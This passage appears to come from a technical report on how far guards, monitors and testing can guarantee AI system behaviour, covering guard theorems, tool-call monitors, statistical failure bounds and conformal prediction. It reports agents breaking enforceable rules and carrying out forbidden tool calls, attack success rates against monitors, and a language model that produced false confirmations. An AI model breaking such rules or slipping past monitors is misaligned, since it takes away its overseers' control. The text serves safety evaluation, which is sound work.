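Glia and TypeSafe AI get their zeros by not letting the model write. A buyer might prefer to let the model write freely and have a guard catch every bad output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves exactly when a guard can do this in principle.

In their setup, a policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a guard is any program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. An exact guard never passes a forbidden output or blocks an allowed one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string is forbidden. The theorem is that if the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

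One direction is easy. If an algorithm can decide the policy, use it as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some string w is forbidden. The guard only has to be right about outputs the model could produce from the given prompt, so we first need a prompt that can produce w. To find one, we run the model on each combination of prompt and random seed until it produces w. This search must end, because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard w together with that prompt, and its verdict must be correct. The same method works for every string, so the policy is decidable.

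With an undecidable policy, no guard can be wrong about only a finite number of strings. If one were, we could correct its errors with a finite list and so decide the policy. A guard with no false accepts must therefore have infinitely many false rejects. This holds even if the guard is a language model, however capable.

Some policies that people care about are undecidable. One example is "block any program that would ever delete the customer database". Given any program M, we can write a second program that runs M and then deletes the database if M finishes. A perfect guard would block the second program exactly when M finishes, but Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. The policy "block every false statement of arithmetic" is also undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By contrast, a list of banned phrases is decidable,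 and so is "block any program that deletes the database within its first million steps", because the guard can run the program for that many steps and check whether it does.

### What the theorem leaves open

It would be easy to misuse this result as an argument that guardrails don't work, and Amer and colleagues are careful to prevent that.

Their theorem doesn't apply to a model with a limit on the length of its outputs, and nearly every deployed model has one. The limit makes the number of forbidden outputs finite, so a lookup table of all of them would be an exact guard. Building that table is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 500 tokens, and someone would have to label each of them. The airline's real obstacles are that nobody has written down exactly which replies are acceptable and nobody knows how to check them all, and neither has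 much to do with undecidability.

The theorem's most important limit is that it sets no minimum error rate. It concerns the number of strings a guard misjudges, and infinitely many wrong verdicts can still have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any δ above zero, some finite set of strings has a total probability of more than 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else has no false accepts, and it wrongly blocks a permitted output with a probability below δ, even when the policy is undecidable. But somebody has to know which strings in the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can work that out for every such set.

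Glia's Strict Mode is close to this construction, with bank employees doing the sorting. But the theorem doesn't cover whether an answer fits the question, because Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, whatever the prompt. The 30-day reply is on the approved list, so a guard that passes it is exact by their definition, even though the reply is wrong for the customer's question. For most customer service, the specification has to cover pairs of questions and answers.

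A low average error rate also gives little protection when an attacker picks the inputs. Suppose 1 use in 100 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks get a forbidden output past the guard, and each success costs the company $400. The expected loss is at least 0.01 × 0.05 × $400, or 20 cents per use, even if the guard never makes a mistake with ordinary customers. An imperfect guard has this problem even when the policy is decidable.

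Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning or effect should be written as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. These are nearly the same blanks to fill in as in the previous section.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every computable language model must give wrong answers relative to some computable "ground truth". They list all the models and all the questions, and define the true answer to question number n so that it differs from what each of the first n models would answer. Every model is then wrong from some question onwards. The proof is correct, but its true answers are chosen to contradict the models, so it doesn't let us estimate how often a model will be wrong about baggage fees. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

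*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a result closer to practice, a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies of real text. The result applies only to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. If many such facts appear only once in the training data, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A calibrated model must then give substantial probability to statements of this kind that it has never seen, and most of those are false. Its hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the data.

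Under both results, a model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this point in September 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They extend the earlier bound and argue that models keep guessing after further training because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". But they say hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

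Strict Mode works much like that program, except for the matching step. The program matches questions exactly, but a bank's customers phrase the same question in thousands of ways, so Glia needs a learned component to do the matching. Declining to answer removes all errors only if the system declines every time it would have been wrong, and a learned component will sometimes fail to do so. In Islam's test, for example, a bank using Jev would have had to send about 40% of the messages to a person to get 95% of its automatic answers right.

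### Monitoring actions

Exact guarantees are much easier to get for actions than for text. Amer and colleagues contrast a guard, which reads a program before it runs, with a monitor, which watches the program's actions as it runs and can stop it before each one. In a second theorem of the same form as their first, they prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. For actions, this condition is often trivial to meet.

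In the database example, no guard can read every program and determine whether it will ever send the delete command. But a monitor between the program and the database only has to refuse that command when the program sends it. The monitor makes no false accepts or false rejects, provided that people have listed the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one.

The airline's $50 check is a monitor of this kind. A policy can cover whole sequences, so the monitor can also add up all the refunds on a booking, in case a customer asks for nine refunds of $45.

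Monitoring doesn't help if the harmful act is delivering text, because the monitor then has to determine whether the text is acceptable before it goes out, which is the same task the guard already has.

### Which rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues went through the written policies of three test sets for AI agents, sentence by sentence, to see how much of a real policy is about actions that a monitor can check. They asked whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement.

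| Test set | Agent's job | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline service desk | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | in-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

In total, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of these needed only simple methods, most often a check on the details of a tool call, such as whether the ticket to be cancelled belongs to the customer asking. The other five, all in the medical set, needed more elaborate techniques to track the order of events or the flow of information.

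The 74% is a rough guide at best. Hong and colleagues made the classifications themselves, and language models wrote the policy for the medical test set because it didn't come with one. They also picked test sets with checkable rules, which most benchmarks lack.

The requirements that code could not enforce covered tone, following a procedure in order, common-sense judgments such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation, and hallucination. Under τ²-Bench's rules, the agent must not give any information that did not come from the user or the tools, and no simple check on tool calls can enforce that. Preventing hallucination, which is what vendors most like to promise, therefore still needs a learned guard.

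Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". A promise of zero violations would then be true, but a customer who writes "I'd like some money for the delay" would get nothing. Readers of such a promise should compare the rule in the code with the rule the company originally wanted.

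When the rules were only in the model's instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that code could have enforced, depending on the model and the test. Hong and colleagues report 0% with the checks in place. They inferred this figure from the design, since the checks reject every call that breaks a rule, but did not measure it. It would be false if the code had a bug. They did measure whether the checks hindered the agent, and found no sign that they did. On CAR-bench, GPT-5 completed 72% of tasks with the checks and 59% without, perhaps because the explanation that came with a rejected call helped the model correct itself. The gains on the airline tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

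### A monitor with a proof

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with a stronger guarantee. They wrote the policies for three τ²-Bench service desks as 45 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The monitor allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no information is missing. They proved that the program that applies the rules allows a call only when the call satisfies the rules, read as statements of logic.

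They then ran five small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the monitor, the models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With the monitor, they carried out none, and none of the 1,702 calls it stopped went through. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%, and that drop was probably not due to chance.

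Results on a second test set, which consists of attacks, show that the monitor's effects depend heavily on the choice of rules. The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in this test had permission only to read data, not to change it, so the success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, were the only ones where the monitor stopped most attacks without making service worse for ordinary customers.

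The proof assumes that the monitor receives true facts about the state of the system and that every call with consequences passes through the monitor. One of those facts is whether the customer has confirmed a change. In the τ²-Bench experiments, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes produced a confirmation incorrectly. The monitor then allowed the call, as its rules required. This is the "manager approved" problem from the airline's refund check, and a real confirmation button would avoid it.

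The monitor checks only tool calls, so an attack can still succeed if the harm is in the reply. In the customer service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the monitor and 30.2% with it.

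## How much testing supports how strong a claim

The airline can promise only a failure rate for its assistant's replies, and it needs tests to support that number. Suppose its staff randomly sample 3,000 customer messages, run them through the assistant, grade every reply against the refund policy and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above 0%, because an assistant that fails once in 10,000 replies would also pass this test about three times in four. But the result does make much higher failure rates implausible, and the staff can calculate which ones.

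### No failures in n cases

If the assistant fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n good replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Let u be the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate is above u, a clean test has less than a 5% chance of happening, so u is an upper bound at 95% confidence. For large n, u is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The airline's 3,000 clean cases therefore support a promise of at most 1 failure in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

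The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. After x failures in n cases, the upper bound is the rate u at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

C(n,0)(1 − u)ⁿ + C(n,1)u(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,x)uˣ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 0.05,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For low rates, this gives about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. The more familiar "plus or minus" formula relies on a bell curve and breaks down for rare failures. With no failures, it gives 0% plus or minus 0%.

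The same calculation with "x or more" failures gives a lower bound. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper bound after n cases with no failures from 3/n to 3.7/n. For 10 failures in 10,000 cases, the interval runs from about 5 to 18 failures per 10,000.

The table gives the number of independent cases needed to support a promised rate at 95% confidence (one-sided).

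| Promised rate | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | about 2,370 | about 3,880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 77,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 775,000 |

A product is likely to pass the test only if it is much better than the vendor promises. If its true failure rate is exactly the promised 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

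None of these bounds covers an attacker who chooses the messages, or customers who start asking about something new.

### Cases that fail together

Now suppose that the testers wrote only 100 questions and had a language model reword each of them 30 ways. They still have 3,000 messages, but if all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent cases. A clean result then supports a failure rate of at most 3 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. In practice, the supportable limit usually lies between these two rates, and testers can't tell where from a clean result. Replies within one conversation are linked in the same way. Testers can account for this simply by drawing whole conversations at random and counting a conversation as failed if any reply in it fails.

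In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derived bounds for an assessor of a nuclear power plant's protection system who doubts that the tests are independent. They found that assuming independence can make the usual assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how extra testing can become futile. A long run without failures might mean that failures are rare, or only that one success makes the next more likely. An assessor who can't rule out the second explanation may need an infeasible number of further tests, and would do better to look for other evidence first.

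### Tests that the developers have already used

If the vendor fixes each failure and runs the same 3,000 messages again, a clean result shows only that the fixes work on those messages. Bounding the failure rate on other messages takes a fresh sample after each fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can restore confidence. For the airline's assistant, a fix is often a new model or new instructions, either of which can change the reply to any message.

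Picking the best of several versions makes a clean test result weaker evidence. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions, all with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and tests each on its own 3,000 fresh messages. Each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The vendor can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. Each version then needs only twice as many test cases to support the same claim, provided the vendor discloses how many versions it tried.

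### A grader that misses failures

Grading 300,000 replies at two minutes each would take one person more than five years, so a vendor will probably use a language model instead. Suppose this grader catches 80% of failures. If the system's failure rate is p, the probability that a case fails and is flagged is 0.8p. If the grader flags nothing in n cases, 0.8p is at most about 3/n, so p is at most about 3.75/n, which is a quarter higher than the bound with a perfect grader. The airline's 3,000 cases then support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 800, instead of 1 in 1,000.

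That weakens the bound only slightly if the 80% is right, but the airline has to measure the grader's catch rate. Suppose people collect 100 failing replies and the grader flags 80 of them. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives 97.5% confidence that the grader's true catch rate is at least 71%. Using 97.5% confidence for the other bound too, which makes it 3.7/n, keeps the combined confidence at 95%. The combined bound is 3.7/(0.71n), or about 5.2/n, which is roughly 1 in 575 for 3,000 cases.

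Finding the failing replies may be the hardest part. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 replies, people would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 failures. Testers can write bad replies, but planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, which would make the grader look better than it is. People could also recheck a random sample of the replies that the grader passed. To show that at most 1 in 1,000 of these is bad, they would need 3,000 clean rechecks, as many as they would need without a grader.

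A grader also raises false alarms. If it flags a share f of all replies, catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share a of the acceptable replies, then

f = s·p + a·(1 − p), so p = (f − a) ÷ (s − a).

If a grader flags 5% of replies, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies, the corrected failure rate is 2.6%, about half the raw figure. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It falls to 1.3% if the grader wrongly flags 4% of acceptable replies, and rises to 3.8% if it wrongly flags 2%. The human-labelled subsample therefore has to include enough acceptable replies to measure the false-alarm rate, a, well, and enough failures to measure the share of failures caught, s.

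*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for this formula that allows for uncertainty in all three measured shares. The paper's simulations used 1,000 test cases, 200 human labels and a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At most levels of accuracy, an interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value.

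They also worked out when using a grader gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than using the same human labels to measure it directly. According to their formula for large samples, if half of all replies fail, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad replies improves precision once it is right about 85% of the time. If only 1% of replies fail, it must be right more than 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven language models could judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

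A buyer may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of that question, with a stricter pass mark when there are few human labels. The test controls the risk of passing a bad product only approximately, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. In their main simulation the limit was 25%, far above any failure rate a vendor would advertise. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases. They also warn against using the same labels both to choose the grader and to measure its errors.

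### The probability of harm from one prompt

The bounds so far concern a mix of messages. A language model can also give many different replies to the same message. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The upper bound comes from sampling replies and computing the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. The lower bound uses a different method that needs no confidence level.

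A model's possible replies form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and the model assigns each branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path from the root gives the chance that a reply begins with those tokens. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful partial reply stays harmful whatever follows. Their program explores part of the tree, and whenever it reaches a harmful partial reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. No reply is counted twice, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however little of the tree the program has explored.

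The search order affects only how fast the total grows. To find harmful branches early, the program compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and favours branches that are likely and similar to the harmful ones.

These are four of their results, for a temperature of 1 and a model that picks from its 20 most likely tokens. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens.

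| Model and request | Harmful share of sampled replies | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for an authorised person | 0% | 0% to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 0% | 0% to 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 24% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

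The tree search is useful in the first two rows, where sampling found no harmful replies. In the other two, harmful replies were common enough to appear in a small sample, and sampling gave a far higher lower bound than the tree search did. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens allow only about 11 replies in the first row and 70 in the second. More sampling would lower them at the usual rate of 3.7/n, where n is the number of replies sampled.

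A lower bound can refute a promise but can't support one. The second row disproves a vendor's claim that this model will never give a harmful reply to this prompt, but the true rate of harmful replies could still be one in a million or one in a hundred.

Both bounds depend on the function that labels replies as harmful, which Nazeri and colleagues call a safety oracle. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In most of their experiments it is a short word list, so "harmful" means only that the reply contains a listed word. The list for the Wi-Fi request includes Scapy, an ordinary networking library. One reply that was counted as harmful says Wi-Fi hacking is a serious offence and then offers Scapy for "network-related tasks".

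A word list at least satisfies the tree's assumption that a flagged reply stays flagged, since no later text can remove a word from the reply. A learned classifier might flag the first half of a sentence and then pass the whole sentence. Its false alarms could push the lower bound above the true probability of harm, and its misses could push the upper bound below it. People can partly check the lower bound by reading the replies the search found. The upper bound needs the same correction as any other test with a grader that makes mistakes.

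### Why an estimate is not a bound

A bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to rewordings of it. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply went from about 1 in a million to 19%.

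Measuring a probability of 1 in a million by ordinary sampling would have taken impractically many samples, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies much more often. They then sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful reply by how likely it was in the original model compared with the altered one. If the altered model produces a reply 1,000 times as often as the original, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. In their tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

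This method gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be much too low. If the original model has a way of being harmful that the altered one almost never uses, the samples will probably not include it, and nothing in them will show that it is missing. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is a good check at 1 in 1,000 but can't confirm an estimate of 1 in a million. They also used a learned judge, and acknowledge that its errors carry over into the estimates.

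In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to produce a bad output, fit a line to the ten worst (on a suitable logarithmic scale), and extend the line to predict the worst prompt among tens of thousands. When they forecast how likely a model was to give dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time.

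That is impressive for a forecast. A simpler method that Jones and colleagues used for comparison was too low 72% of the time. But a 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so nobody should put such a forecast into a contract as a maximum. The line may also bend beyond the range anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues tested predictions for up to 90,000 prompts in this experiment, whereas a popular service receives billions.

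*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier found the same need to go beyond ordinary sampling. It compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a small model's internal activity. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

Some guards now output estimates of this kind while they run. *ProbGuard*, by Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), reads the first few tokens of a reply and estimates the probability that the rest will be unsafe. To train it, they sampled 16 continuations of each opening and had a learned judge score them. If all 16 look safe, the training target is close to 0%, but 16 clean samples are consistent with a true risk of up to 17% at 95% confidence. The guard may still rank openings well by risk, and a developer can use its estimates to decide which replies to stop or where to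 test next. To promise a maximum failure rate for the guard, the developer would have to test it on fresh cases and compute a bound in the usual way.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But it is difficult to demonstrate that the software meets it.

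*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. As the programmers removed the first six bugs, the program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued perfectly, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between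 the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than customers use them. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure drops to 1.3 years. The airline's assistant is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a vendor can run hundreds of thousands of test messages in parallel. But someone still has to judge whether each reply was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had likewise made very long tests of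 ordinary software feasible, and that doubts about whether the test could recognise a failure had become more important.

They also corrected a common misreading, explaining that they had set no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what else the assessor knows. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

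Engineers drew opposite conclusions from the original argument. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some wanted to drop the numbers and insist on better development practices, while others thought regulators had been right to approve aircraft software without a statistical demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this disagreement is still about probabilities, because the question is which practices lead to fewer accidents. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

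A more constructive reply is to combine tests with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that software has no faults at all. Suppose an assessor reads the few lines of code behind the airline's $50 check and judges that there is a 50% chance they have no faults. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the check's failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is below 5%, whatever the assessor believed about its possible faults. The probability that it never fails, even over a billion uses, is still at least 50%. Researchers continue to develop conservative methods of this kind, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

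An assessor who starts from a substantial probability that a system is perfect needs less testing to support a claim about its failure rate. This helps much less with a learned filter, because nobody who has seen one at work would give even odds that it never makes a mistake. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by testing, the vendor would still need about 300,000 independent cases without a failure, and a reliable way to grade them.

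## Conformal prediction: a stated error rate, on average

Conformal prediction lets a vendor choose an error rate, such as 10%, and then finds a threshold at which the system meets it, usually by making the system's outputs less specific. A test, by contrast, only measures the failure rate of a finished product. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. Its proof assumes nothing about how accurate the model is, which is unusual for a guarantee about a learned component.

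### Setting the threshold

Suppose a learned classifier sorts the airline's incoming messages into 20 topics by giving each topic a probability. The airline wants a short list of topics for each message that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, so that a human agent can choose from it. In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the staff would do the following:

1. Collect n messages that the classifier did not see in training, and label each with its correct topic. These are the calibration cases.
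2. Give each calibration case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct topic. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the airline will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For each new message, list every topic for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the threshold.

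With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list for a new message contains every topic that the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. The list might have one topic for a clear message and four for a confusing one.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short proof that this works. The list contains the correct topic exactly when the new message's score is at or below the threshold. Assume that the 99 calibration messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that we could shuffle them without changing their joint probabilities. This is true, for example, if the airline draws all 100 at random from the same stream. If we sort all 100 scores together, the new one is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It is at or below the threshold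 if it lands in one of the first 90, so the probability is 90/100. In general, if no two scores are equal,

P(the list contains the correct topic) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is called the coverage. Ties between scores can only raise it, and without ties the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to it.

The proof works for any classifier, including a useless one. If the classifier's probabilities were random noise, the lists would still contain the right topic 90% of the time, but they would include about 18 of the 20 topics. So a vendor that reports coverage should also report how long the lists are.

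### Good and bad luck with the calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over messages. A vendor usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for months, and its true coverage will be somewhat above or below 90%.

If the cases are independent, the coverage for one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof that replaces each score with its percentile among all the scores that could occur. The calibration percentiles are then independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

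*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of true coverage across calibration sets as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About nine in ten calibration sets lead to a true coverage between 85% and 94%, and about 6% lead to coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a vendor gets a calibration set that leads to low coverage. The vendor can't tell from the calibration cases alone whether it has such a set.

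A larger calibration set reduces the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. The vendor can also choose a stricter threshold. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. Like the bounds from testing, the guarantee then has a rate and a confidence level.

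High coverage targets need many calibration cases. For a target of 99.9% with n = 99, k is ⌈100 × 0.999⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and lists every topic for every message. The threshold is finite only if n is at least 999. With n = 999, it is the largest score, and the true coverage is still below 99.9% for about 37% of calibration sets. To get at least 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the vendor needs about 3,000 cases, the same number of clean test cases needed to support a promise of at most 1 failure in 1,000.

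### Deleting doubtful claims

The airline's assistant writes replies in free text rather than choosing from a list of 20 topics, so the method has to be adapted. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts it by making answers less specific until they are likely enough to be correct. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. The system scores each claim, deletes those that score too low, and has GPT-4 merge the rest back into a text. The scoring method that worked best had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.

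To find the threshold, people label every claim in the calibration answers as true or false. Each calibration answer then gets the score of its best-supported false claim, or the lowest possible score if all its claims are true. Suppose a reply about refunds makes four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the five extra answers, and only the claim that appears in 2 is false. The reply's score is 2, because the filter has to delete every claim scoring 2 or less to remove the false one. This also deletes the true claim that appeared only once.

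The threshold is again the k-th smallest of these scores, and the proof is the same as before. With probability at least 1 − α, the new answer's best-supported false claim scores at or below the threshold, so the filter deletes it and every other false claim. An answer counts as an error if even one false claim remains, which is stricter than counting claims individually.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three test sets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels.

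| Test set | Task | Correct answers before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | short biographies | 30% | 80% |
| NaturalQuestions | questions that people typed into Google | 78% | 93% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 75% | 95% |

Getting the biographies to about 80% required deleting around half of their claims. Gains of about 15 percentage points required deleting roughly a quarter of the claims on NaturalQuestions and a tenth on MATH. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would start from a higher rate on these questions, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method has changed less, and later papers still use it as the baseline.

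Mohri and Hashimoto also randomly split each set of questions in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the results closely matched the target. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits, which isn't surprising with only 25 calibration cases.

Deletion can leave a response that is correct but of little use. One MATH problem asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i, so it got 3i instead of i. The filter removed the error, and the remaining response counts as a success even though it contains only the correct steps for i⁵ and i⁴⁵ and no final answer.

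For an airline, a deletion could even mislead the customer. Suppose a draft reply says that the fare is refundable, and then that refunds end once the customer has flown any part of the ticket. If the filter deletes the second claim, the first may still be true of the fare in general, but a customer who has flown half the ticket will misunderstand it. The guarantee covers this kind of error only if the people who labelled the calibration claims judged the reply the customer would see, rather than each claim alone.

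The merging step raises a similar problem. Labelling each claim once is enough only if merging neither adds nor removes claims, which Mohri and Hashimoto state as an assumption. GPT-4 did the merging in their experiments, so the assumption could fail. The airline could avoid the problem by using a fixed rule to list the surviving claims.

### How 90% can hide 60%

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, meaning that the system is right at the stated rate on average over all cases. Suppose a fifth of the airline's messages are hard, perhaps because they concern tickets with several airlines or half-flown journeys. If the filtered replies are correct for 97.5% of the easy messages and 60% of the hard ones, the overall rate is

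0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%.

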